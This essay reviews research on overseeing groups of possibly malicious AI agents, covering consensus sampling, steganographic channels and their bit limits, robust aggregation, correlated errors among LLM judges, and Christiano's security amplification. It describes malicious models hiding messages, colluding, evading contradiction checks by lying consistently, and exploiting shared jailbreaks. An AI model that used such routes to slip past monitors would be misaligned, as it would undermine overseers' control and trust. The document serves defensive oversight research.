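Discussion gives a persuasive adversary a chance to sway the other agents, and inspecting its work may not help. A model can use steganography to hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture or paragraph, and for some versions there are proofs that no efficient inspection of the output can detect it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a rule that uses only the probability each model gives to an output, without discussion or inspection. A language model can compute this probability by multiplying the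 probabilities of the successive tokens.

An output that two models produce independently is reasonably safe to use even if one of them is malicious, because the other would have produced it anyway. Long outputs almost never match exactly, so the algorithm checks whether other models could easily have produced the same one. It takes *k* models, a number *s* of them that the overseer is willing to assume are safe, and a maximum number of rounds *R*. In each round it picks a model at random, draws an output from it and looks up the probability that each of the *k* models gives to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest probabilities divided by the average of all *k*. Otherwise it tries again, and after *R* rejections it abstains, giving no answer.

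The table applies the rule to three models with *s* = 2. The possible outputs are two good ones, *a* and *b*, and a bad one. Model 3 is malicious and always produces the bad output.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 68% |
| *b* | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 67% |
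| bad | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0% |

The algorithm draws the bad output in a third of rounds and always rejects it, without any information about which model is malicious or which output is bad. It returns *a* in 25% of rounds and *b* in 20%, and goes on to another round in the remaining 55%. With *R* = 5, it abstains with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%.

The general guarantee follows from a bound on the risk in a single round. The chance of drawing an output is the average of the probabilities that the *k* models give it. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance cancels that average and leaves the average of the *s* smallest probabilities, which is at most the average over the *s* safest models. Summing over all the bad outputs shows that the chance of returning one in a given round is at most the average risk of the *s* safest models. Over *R* rounds, it is at most *R* times that average.

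The argument works for any set of outputs, so nobody has to define harm in advance. The safe models don't have to be perfect either. If models 1 and 2 each produced the bad output 1% of the time, with the rest of their probability divided as before, the limit on the chance of returning it would be 5%. The actual chance would be about 2%, compared with 34% if the output came from a model picked at random.

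Model 3 still has some influence. If it put all its probability on *a*, the share of *a* answers would rise from 56% to 73%. It could use this to send a message, for instance by favouring *a* on some days and *b* on others. Kalai and colleagues prove that each answer can carry at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits of such a message. The algorithm behaves as if it drew *R* outputs from the safe models and let the malicious ones choose which of them to return, if any. With *R* = 3 there are four choices, which is two bits. Sending a 67-bit secret, about the length of a 20-digit card number, would take at least 34 answers. The limit applies to each answer separately, so an overseer who asks many questions gets less protection.

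### When the safe models disagree

This protection also prevents the group from using an idea that occurs to only one model, however good the idea is. Kalai and colleagues think this limitation is unavoidable, since the only model with a brilliant idea could also be the malicious one. They give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency adopted and that later turned out to contain a back door for the National Security Agency.

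How often the group abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It ranges from 0 for models that never produce the same output to 1 for identical models. Models 1 and 2 in the table have an overlap of 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.9. With three models, two of them safe, each round succeeds with a probability of at least half the overlap. If the overlap is only 0.2, the chance of abstaining after *R* rounds is at most 0.9^*R*, so it takes 22 rounds to guarantee at least a 90% chance of an answer. The limit on risk is then 22 times the average risk of the safe models, which is acceptable if they fail once in a million outputs but not if they fail once in a hundred. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule could abstain less often without a higher worst-case risk.

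Safe models can have almost no overlap on long texts. If one always writes "colour" and the other always writes "color", a malicious third model can block every text that contains the word. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models overlapped very little despite having the same kind of training. Overlap is much easier to achieve on yes-or-no choices, chemical formulas and other tightly specified answers. For longer work, the researchers suggest having large models give short hints to a small model that is unlikely to hide anything and that always writes the final text. Nobody has yet shown that this produces enough overlap to be useful.

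One test of consensus sampling used pictures from Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model. Two sources were ordinary runs of the model, and the third hid a made-up card number in each picture, which could be recovered from all 150 of its pictures. On 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. Picking a source at random would have returned such a picture a third of the time. This was an easy case because the two safe sources were the same model, so their output distributions overlapped completely, unlike those of separately developed models.

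The guarantee also fails if too many models share a weakness. To exploit this with a back door, an attacker has to plant the same one in more than *k* − *s* of the models. But some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) work on many models at once, and the rule offers little protection against them.

The group can limit the risk of bad outputs without a safe majority, but it needs one to produce answers. In Christiano's crowd of ten, the overseer could set *s* to 2 and the limit on risk would still hold. But the eight malicious agents could each put all their probability on a different useless output. At least seven of the ten agents would then assign zero probability to any output the group considered. The two smallest probabilities would therefore always be zero, and the group would never answer.

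### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), published a month after the original algorithm, replaces abstention with a fallback. If all *R* rounds fail, the algorithm goes back to the outputs it has rejected and keeps those that had the highest chance of acceptance, up to *s* of them. For each one it adds up the *k* − *s* largest probabilities that any models gave it, and returns the output with the highest total. This adds a term to the limit on risk, which becomes

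*R* × (average risk of the *s* safest models) + (1 − Z)^*R* × ρ.

Z is the chance that a single round succeeds, and ρ is the chance that the fallback returns a bad answer. The second term is negligible if Z is reasonably large and there are enough rounds. But abstention is a serious problem mainly when Z is tiny, and then the fallback produces nearly every answer.

It can also return an output that the original algorithm would never have returned. In the example with three models, the fallback runs about 5% of the time and keeps two of the five rejected outputs. The bad output is one of the two if it accounted for at least four of the five rejections. The fallback then returns it, because the fallback uses only the single largest probability, and model 3 gives the bad output a probability of 1. This happens in about 1.7% of all runs.

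The reported results look much better than that. In tests where fewer than half the models were unsafe, safe models answered 20% of prompts with consensus sampling and 83% with the fallback, while abstentions fell from 72% to zero. But the share of prompts answered by safe models counts abstentions as failures. The share answered by unsafe models also rose, from 8% to 17%, and from 16% to 32% when the unsafe models colluded. An overseer who would rather have no answer than a dangerous one should therefore prefer the original consensus sampling. The unsafe models were also simulated, and the tests recorded which model produced each answer instead of whether the answer did any harm.

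*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* adds a way to learn from mistakes. If someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and stops using that model on similar tasks. About 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe. The method requires someone who can check answers after the fact, and an overseer who can do that has better options, even when most of the agents are malicious.

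### A helpful minority and a few trusted checks

A helpful minority can't be identified from its answers alone. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) explain why in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*. Suppose two agents in ten rate a set of reports honestly. Two malicious agents could agree to shuffle the honest pair's ratings among the reports. Their ratings would be just as consistent as the honest ones, and other pairs could do the same with other shuffles. Only someone with independent knowledge of a few reports could tell which pair was honest.

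The number of checks can be small. If the helpful agents broadly agree, they form a cluster, and if one in five agents is helpful, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size. Malicious agents that stay close to the helpful cluster can't do much damage, and those that move away from it end up in a cluster of their own. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) turns this observation into a general method. An algorithm first produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is nearly right, and the overseer then uses trusted data to choose among them. The number of trusted data points needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

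Suppose five pairs of agents have each sorted a thousand reports into sound and unsound. One pair is right about all of them, and each of the other four is wrong about at least 200. The overseer checks 20 reports at random. Each dishonest pair passes all 20 checks with probability at most 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so the overseer has at least a 95% chance of catching all four. Twenty checks would be just as effective for a million reports with the same error rates, and with ten pairs instead of five the overseer would need only four more. Random checks are much weaker against rare dishonesty, since a pair that lies about only one report in a hundred passes all 20 checks 82% of the time.

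Each agent rates only a few items, and two agents may have rated none of the same items. Steinhardt and colleagues fill in the gaps by looking for a simple pattern across the table of ratings, since helpful agents should have roughly the same favourites. They also require every agent's list of favourites to be the same length, because otherwise a spammer could gain influence by giving half of the items the top rating. Helpful agents may be harsher or more lenient than the overseer, as long as they rank the items in roughly the same order.

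To find the best share β of the items, with an average quality within ε of the ideal selection, the overseer has to rate about 1/(βε²) items. Each agent has to rate about 1/(βα³ε⁴), where α is the share of agents that are helpful. Neither number grows with the number of agents. If one agent in five is helpful and the overseer wants the best half of the items to within 0.1, the formulas give about 200 ratings for the overseer and 2.5 million for each agent, leaving out constants and logarithms. Rating 2.5 million items would be impractical for a person and would take a lot of computation even for an AI agent. The overseer's number is close to the minimum possible, but Steinhardt and colleagues think a better method could probably reduce the number for each agent.

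### Checking only what is in dispute

An overseer can learn more from each check by choosing questions on which the agents disagree. Zeng and Shen (2021) use this approach in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* to train a classifier on labels from a crowd in which as many as 80% of the workers may be malicious.

A simple version works for Christiano's ten agents, if the two helpful ones never make a mistake and every question has a yes-or-no answer. The overseer accepts an answer without checking it if at most one agent disagrees, because at least one helpful agent must have given that answer. Otherwise, the overseer looks up the true answer and dismisses every agent who got it wrong. At least two agents gave each answer, so each check removes at least two malicious agents and no helpful ones. Since eight agents are malicious, the overseer never needs more than four checks, however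 many questions there are.

Zeng and Shen call this a win-win argument, because malicious agents must either give the right answer or expose themselves. The argument also covers an agent that behaves well for years and then lies about something important, because the helpful agents will disagree with the lie and trigger a check. Christiano's scheme of points and challenges relies on the same kind of objection, but Zeng and Shen's method assumes the overseer can look up the truth instead of having to judge an argument.

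The assumption that helpful agents never err is almost as demanding. If the two helpful agents disagree, the overseer will dismiss one of them. Zeng and Shen allow for some mistakes, but their proof requires an error rate below α/16 on every question. When one worker in five is helpful, that means fewer than 1.25% of answers can be wrong, and a weakly helpful agent errs far more often than that.

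### How small can the minority be?

If the crowd is very large, the helpful share can be far below one in five. In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) consider evaluators who each give yes-or-no verdicts on a small random set of items. If each evaluator judges three items, there are eight possible patterns of verdicts. If more than one-eighth of the evaluators are helpful and accurate, the true pattern for any three items will make up more than one-eighth of the reports about them, whatever everyone else does. The algorithm rules out every pattern that makes up one-eighth or less of the reports. This always keeps the true pattern and eliminates at least one false one, since eight patterns can't each make up more than one-eighth of the reports.

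Doing this for every set of three items leaves only a limited number of substantially different ways to fill in the whole list. A fixed number of trusted answers is then enough to choose one that is nearly right, however long the list is. In the simplest case, the surviving patterns might show only that all the items have the same answer, so one trusted answer would settle every item.

An evaluator who judges ten items can give 1,024 possible patterns of answers, so the method works if just over one evaluator in 1,024 is helpful. If helpful evaluators get each item wrong with probability *p*, and each judges *r* items, the required share is 1/(2 − 2*p*)^*r*. With ten items and a 10% error rate, that is about one in 357. Meister and Valiant prove that the threshold can't be lowered, because at exactly that share the malicious evaluators can make every pattern equally common, which leaves no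 information in the reports.

The main obstacle is the number of evaluators required, which grows roughly as the number of items to the power *r*, where *r* is the number of items each evaluator judges. A list of 100 items would need about a million evaluators if each judged three items, or 10²⁰ if each judged ten. The result shows that a tiny minority can leave a recoverable trace, but few overseers could gather enough evaluators to recover it.

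Precise numerical answers are expensive too. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, study the problem of finding the centre of a bell-shaped cloud of data points when only a share α of the points belong to it. Earlier methods returned a short list of candidates, but even the best candidate could be more than a standard deviation away from the true centre. Chen and colleagues prove that a longer list can contain a candidate within any distance ε, and that its length doesn't depend on how many quantities each data point records. It has to contain about

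exp(log²(1/α)/ε²)

candidates, and choosing one takes about log²(1/α)/ε⁴ trusted points. If a fifth of the data is good, the formulas give about 32,000 candidates and 41 trusted points for an error of half a standard deviation, leaving out constants. For an error of a tenth, they give more than 10¹¹² candidates and about 26,000 trusted points. A little trusted data therefore buys a rough answer much more readily than an exact one.

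### Learning from how things turn out

The people affected by the results can also do the checking. Christiano's doctoral thesis, *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (2017), studies systems that recommend things to many users and learn from their reports. A dishonest merchant might pay for thousands of good reviews, and an ordinary learning algorithm would then recommend that merchant to everyone. The algorithm would be doing its assigned task of finding well-reviewed merchants, while honest users lost money.

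Christiano designed algorithms under which honest users do almost as well as if they had known one another from the start, pooled their reports and ignored everyone else. For each possible rule for choosing merchants, the algorithms learn whose reports to count when judging that rule. If fake users report terrible results from a good rule, the algorithms gradually stop applying that rule to them, and their reports no longer count against it for other users. The guarantee holds simultaneously for every group whose members would benefit from sharing their experience, so the algorithms don't need a definition of honesty. It holds even if manipulators supply most of the data.

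The extra loss for each user is roughly √(*k*α), where *k* is the number of decisions per user and α is now the share of users who are manipulative. If a bad decision costs one unit and a fifth of users are manipulative, the extra loss is about 4.5 units over 100 decisions and 45 units over 10,000, again leaving out constants. The loss per decision falls from about 0.045 units to 0.0045. For a user's first decision, the formula gives 0.45 units, which is hardly any protection.

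A map of friendships between users helps a great deal. It lets the formula use the share of honest users' friends who are manipulative, which should be much lower than the share of all users who are manipulative. If 1% of those friends are manipulative, the extra loss on the first decision is only about 0.1 units. AI agents have no obvious equivalent of friendship, but a record of which agents came from the same developer might serve a similar purpose.

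Enough manipulators can still do a lot of damage in total, because each one adds to the loss. Christiano suggested charging every user an entry fee and redistributing the money so that newcomers could do no net harm, but left this as an open problem. The method also relies on users finding out fairly soon how each decision turned out, which is reasonable for a purchase from a merchant but not for a new transit system. The guarantee limits total loss over many decisions, so it gives little protection against a single decision that does irreversible harm.

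## How much of the gain is lost when agents share the same flaws?

Every way of combining agents works less well when they make the same mistakes, and copies of one model make very similar mistakes. Suppose an overseer asks a model how many bricks a city's houses contain, and the true answer is about a billion. If the model overestimates the number of bricks in a house, its answers might range from 5 to 20 billion and centre on 10 billion. Averaging thirty runs removes most of the variation between them but not the shared overestimate, so the result is still very close to 10 billion.

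In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open models 529 estimation questions, known as Fermi problems, and collected 2.5 million answers. In a typical model, about 91% of the variation in error came from mistakes that every run made on the same question, and 9% came from differences between runs. Teams of thirty copies therefore had 1.7% less error than a single copy. If the copies had erred independently, with no common bias on any question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

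Raising the copies' temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, spread their answers more than four times as widely but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. When agents saw one another's answers and revised their own, disagreement within a team fell by 93%, but their shared error stayed the same. An overseer could easily mistake that agreement for a sign that the agents had found the right answer. The models were small or medium-sized and answered without extended reasoning, so the figures may differ for stronger models.

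### Counting effective votes

One way to express the loss is to ask how many independent voters would be as informative as the group. For *k* agents, this number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 if one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and 1 if the agents always fail together.

Averaging *k* independent scores divides their variance by *k*. If every pair of scores has a correlation of φ, averaging them divides the variance by only k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), so the group is equivalent to that many independent scores. Thirty copies with a correlation of 0.906, the typical figure in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, are equivalent to 1.10 independent scores.

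*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine leading models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

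These judges were each wrong about 32% of the time. At a correlation of 0.391, when one judge is wrong, another has a 59% chance of being wrong too.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that the panel would have scored about 94% if the judges had erred independently. Differences in difficulty between sentences explained only 7% of this gap. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

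Better weighting recovered very little of the lost gain. Giving more weight to judges that were more accurate on questions with known answers raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across four datasets, the best of the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap. A method that used the correlations directly closed 21% of it on one dataset but did worse than a simple vote on another. Removing a judge sometimes helped more. The panel gained 1.3 percentage points without Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was about as accurate as the average judge but made many of the same mistakes as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

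Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456 and reduced the panel's worth to 1.94 votes. Panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, though Kohli's estimate treats the people as interchangeable. Some of the judges' shared "errors" may come from ambiguous sentences on which people disagreed, but ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed.

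### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice would have given 33%. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

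Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different developers did. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their developers and designs differed. If this trend continues, replacing weak agents with better ones will reduce the number of mistakes, but the whole group will share a larger fraction of those that remain.

The trend also affects selectors. A judge model will probably mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same developer. Changing the type of judge may not avoid the problem, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of model built for grading.

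### Questions that every agent gets wrong

The co-failure rate is the share of questions that every agent in a group gets wrong. Any rule that picks one of the agents' answers must also get those questions wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed one minus the co-failure rate.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that pairwise correlations, which researchers usually report, don't determine this rate. The table illustrates why with two groups of three agents, each answering 100 questions.

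| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions exactly one agent gets wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Questions exactly two agents get wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Questions all three agents get wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy of each agent | 80% | 80% |
| Questions any given pair both get wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation between two agents' errors | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Accuracy of a perfect selector | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 90% | 70% |

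Comparing the agents two at a time can't distinguish the groups, and both have 1.71 effective votes. But no selector can get more than 90% right in group A, while a perfect one would get everything right in group B. A majority vote does well in group A but worse than a single agent in group B. The number of effective votes is therefore a useful warning about redundancy, but it doesn't determine how accurate a vote or any other selector will be.

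Chen measured co-failure among 67 models from 21 providers. The best model solved 83.6% of 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, a co-failure rate of 5.2%, so a selector that always picked a correct answer when there was one would have scored 94.8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a co-failure rate of only 2.1%, and a more detailed version predicted 2.3%. The shortfall grew with the number of models. Chen attributes this to a few problems that every model fails on for a common reason. Adding models makes it less likely that they all fail by coincidence, but they still all fail on these problems.

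Seventeen problems is a small count, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Grading errors could also change the result. An earlier version of Chen's automatic grader had mis-scored wordy models, in one case by 26 percentage points. On programming problems the co-failure rate was 7.9%, but that is only five problems out of 63.

At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. But when Chen removed the options from 79 questions in the same set and had the models write their own answers, no model answered 10 of them correctly. With a few options and dozens of models, one model will often guess correctly. This raises the highest score a selector could reach, but gives the selector no way to recognise the lucky guess.

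Even where perfect selection would have scored high, actual selectors fell well short. On a mixed set of easier questions, Chen trained a program to predict which of 15 models should answer each one. It scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for always using the best single model. A language model given the same job chose that model every time, so it gained nothing.

The ceiling applies to voting and filtering, but not to splitting a question into parts. An overseer can estimate how often the agents fail on the same question by using questions with known answers, though that rate may well be higher on questions nobody can grade.

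### Finding shared errors without an answer key

According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges make without assumptions about how they err. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) partly get around this by looking for contradictions.

One check for shared mistakes is to ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72, and then whether it is larger. Exactly one of these claims is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share a mistake, and we can tell without an answer key. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are consistent, and the check can't distinguish their shared mistake from agreement on the truth. Suppose two models go through 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they also both accept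 the true claim in six of those ten, the check reveals a shared error rate of at least 6% and misses the other 4%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The contradiction check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. The check works worst on models that give consistent answers, and a malicious agent could evade it by telling the same lie each time.

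They also trained a detector on the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally. Given one false claim and one true claim that both models had accepted, the detector ranked the false one as more suspicious about 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On kinds of data it hadn't seen in training, this fell to 64–66%. Using both models' activations worked no better than using the better model's alone. A simpler detector, trained only to recognise true claims, reached 90% on familiar data. An overseer looking for shared errors may therefore gain more from a single better judge than from studying how two weaker ones agree.

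### What produces real diversity?

Using models from different developers does not reliably reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing model families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 by one measure, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another measure it rose slightly.

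The chance that two models are both wrong depends on their accuracy as well as the correlation between their errors. If each is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation φ, they are both wrong with probability p² + φp(1 − p). With an error rate of 20%, reducing φ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this chance from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the models in the less correlated pair each have an error rate of 23%, the chance is back up to 9.9%.

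A group can also look diverse just because its members are often wrong. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, examined several scores that developers use to choose models for a group. One score, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, rose almost exactly in step with the models' average error rate, so choosing the group with the highest score would largely mean choosing the worst models. Kim also formed every possible group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. In every group, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong. Yet a majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of the groups on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 5% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.6% on questions about several documents.

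More favourable results usually come from comparing mixed agents with the average model rather than the best one. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, combined three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two agents that differed in both model and persona (a role described in the prompt, such as mathematician) scored 67.7%, while sixteen identical agents scored 65.3%. It took four agents to beat the sixteen when only the model varied and eight when only the persona varied, so changing the model helped more. But the score for identical agents was an average over the three models, so an overseer who already knew which model was best would have gained less from the mixture.

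Mixing different models works best when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar quality with three answers from the best model alone. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated answers, and the mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. On mathematics, where the different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw a similar pattern on Fermi problems. A mixture of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made of copies of just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried did significantly better than copies of the single most accurate model.

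An overseer can also vary the question. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), one model wrote three interpretations of a yes-or-no question and answered each, and a vote decided the final answer. This often did better than asking three different models the original question. If an overseer has some questions with known answers, a program can learn which models add something new. The program in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others', and each model's own accuracy had almost no effect on its weight.

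### When agents share a flaw in their aims

The same mathematics applies when agents sometimes work against the overseer. Suppose each copy of an agent misbehaves at random on one in 1,000 ordinary questions, but 90% of the time on one rare kind of input. If three copies vote, the group misbehaves on about three in a million ordinary questions. On the rare inputs, it misbehaves 97% of the time, or 99.9% with nine copies. Tests on ordinary questions would show misbehavior falling more than 300-fold with three copies, but anyone who knew the rare input could make the group misbehave more reliably than a single agent.

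Christiano illustrated the difference with copies of himself. If he had an irresistible urge to cause destruction on one day in a million, a large group of copies would be much safer than one, because two copies would rarely have the urge at once. But if a clever argument could convince him to sabotage the group's work, ten copies who heard it would all do so.

His approval vote among three agents deals only with the random urge. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was the reader who asked why agents would fail at random. He also found it odd that they would turn against the overseer completely. Shah suggested that agents might start with inputs too small to cause trouble, but then it was unclear why there would be any chance of failure.

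Christiano replied that by "benign" he meant benign on every input. He treated agents that are benign on most inputs but fail on a few as a separate problem, security amplification. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results suggest that this may be the larger of the two problems, since nearly all the error they measured depended on the question. But they measured estimation mistakes, and bad aims may not follow the same pattern.

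Separately trained agents might not all fail on the same inputs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that separately trained models have different weaknesses even when developers use the same recipe. But some jailbreaks work on many models, and iterated amplification normally uses copies of one model, which share all their weaknesses.

### Security amplification

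Christiano's answer is to give each agent only a small piece of the input. The group builds up its understanding by passing questions and short descriptions between members. He called this approach meta-execution.

In one of his examples, an agent fails badly whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If an attacker sends the group a message containing the phrase, one agent sees "not", another sees "playing" and a third sees "solitaire". Each can answer questions about its own word, and from those answers other agents learn that the message makes a claim about someone, that the claim is negative and that it concerns an activity, without seeing the three words together. The attacker would have to get the agents to produce the phrase themselves as they work. The agents can make that harder by choosing their wording at random, even if they don't know which phrase is dangerous.

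The general argument depends on a measure of complexity. Christiano imagines someone generating questions at random by many different methods, and counts a question as more complex the less often it would come up. A question that comes up with probability μ has complexity −log μ, so one that comes up once in a million attempts has a complexity of about 20, using logarithms to base 2. He expected someone to find a better definition.

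Suppose the simplest input that makes an agent misbehave has complexity 40, and the group can break any question into pieces of complexity at most 30. Then no agent receives a harmful input directly. A successful attack on the group has to be complex enough to produce a harmful piece despite the splitting, so it is harder to find than an attack on one agent. Christiano hoped to build groups out of groups in the same way until no attacker could find a working input.

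For this to work, the pieces must be simpler than the original question. Christiano's test is whether someone who sees only one piece could guess the original question. "When did it happen?" could belong to a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu, or thousands of other topics. If a question has 16 pieces, someone who sees one of them should have at most about a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the question.

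The simplest pieces must also be safe. Christiano estimated that ten people could test about two million random questions a year, and that deliberately searching for dangerous ones would make the test at least ten times as effective. He was fairly comfortable assuming that 100 million random questions (a complexity of about 27) would contain no attack on a careful person, but not comfortable assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions (a complexity of about 100).

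Giving each agent only a small part of a task reduces what the group can do. A person can translate a French sentence without being able to explain how, so they can use that skill only if they see the whole sentence. If each agent sees a word or two, the translation gets worse. After enough splitting, no agent may know French, and the group may do no better than suggest looking up the words in a dictionary. Wei Dai, who proposed this example, worried that people's sense of how to be helpful and keep the user in control might disappear in the same way. The Checkers Jumping experiments, in which each agent saw only the current position, showed a milder loss of ability.

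Christiano accepted that the group would lose some skills. In effect, he wrote, the overseer would become someone who could answer only the billion most common questions. The plan depends on whether enough copies of this limited overseer could still solve problems of any difficulty, perhaps by learning to use dictionaries, experts and other outside sources, and Christiano left that question open.

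Splitting is also a weaker defence against a persuasive argument than against a dangerous phrase, because some agent eventually has to judge whether the conclusion follows. That agent could judge a description of the reasoning instead of the argument itself, and another could then judge a description of that judgement. But an attacker might find a bad argument that remains convincing at every level, and adding levels wouldn't protect against it. Christiano found it hard to imagine a clear example and wasn't sure such an argument would count as bad.

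He later added a note to his proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution alone wouldn't be enough. The idea has attracted little work since. One reader who searched LessWrong for it found a single passing mention in three years. Even if it worked, it would remove only the weaknesses an agent inherits from its human overseer, and each round of training can introduce new ones.

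## Can the gain be trained into a new agent and repeated?

Voting and filtering can't supply knowledge that every agent lacks. For larger gains, the overseer can split a question into parts that the agents can answer, and developers can retrain the agent so that the next group starts out more capable. Iterated amplification does both, so its success depends on how much of the gain the agent keeps after each round of training.

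### Splitting a question that no agent can answer

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019, first published in 2016) describes an agent that doesn't know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A thousand copies of it would all give the same reply. But the agent knows how people measure solubility, and that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. An overseer who asks for these facts one at a time can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble.

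The overseer can be slow and wasteful. Christiano imagines an agent that runs in one second and an overseer who has a day, enough time to call the agent more than 80,000 times in a row. Helpers can also call their own helpers, write notes in a shared memory and run programs.

Christiano calls an agent reachable if a chain of amplification and training steps leads to it, with each agent no better than the amplified version of the one before. An obstruction divides all possible agents into two classes, such that amplifying an agent from the lower class never produces one that matches any agent in the upper class. No chain can therefore lead from the lower class to the upper.

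Suppose a person has a yes-or-no reaction to every sequence of bits, with no pattern behind the reactions, and takes in one bit per second. If the overseer has 1,000 seconds, the person can react to sequences of up to 1,000 bits. No number of agents trained on those reactions could work out the reaction to a sequence of 1,001 bits. This matters if the reactions encode a skill, such as making accurate predictions, rather than just noise, because AI systems that have the skill could outcompete those that don't.

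Christiano's more realistic case is a textbook on general relativity written by copies of a person who has never studied calculus, each working for only one day. No copy has time to understand the theory, so the understanding has to be spread across many of them, and they still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano thought this sounded like a hard problem and offered no solution.

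Starting with a weak agent may also help less than it seems. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah pointed out that if someone could efficiently improve any weak agent, they could start with a neural network with random settings and solve the whole problem. Shah found the generous allowance of time and computation more promising.

### A person consulting copies of themselves

Under some simple assumptions, repeated amplification approaches an ideal that Christiano describes in *Humans consulting HCH*. In his example, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano calls this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

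If each copy of Hugh asks ten questions of other copies, and the third level of helpers must answer without help, one answer takes 1,111 copies. With ten levels of helpers, it takes more than 11 billion. Training can approximate the result without running all those copies. The first agent learns to imitate Hugh alone, and the next learns to imitate Hugh with the first agent's help. Each further round adds a level, so reaching HCH itself would take infinitely many rounds.

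HCH also limits what the loop can achieve. If copies of a person can't organise themselves to write the relativity textbook, no amount of amplification starting from that person will produce an agent that can. This is why Christiano thought in 2016 that the most useful experiments would involve people.

Ought (2020) ran an experiment in which participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. For instance, an argument that a reviewer liked a film might rest on claims about two passages, each supported by a further claim. When participants judged only the top-level claim, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. They did better when they judged the individual steps of arguments with one or two levels of support, because they could spot implausible steps in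 the arguments for false claims.

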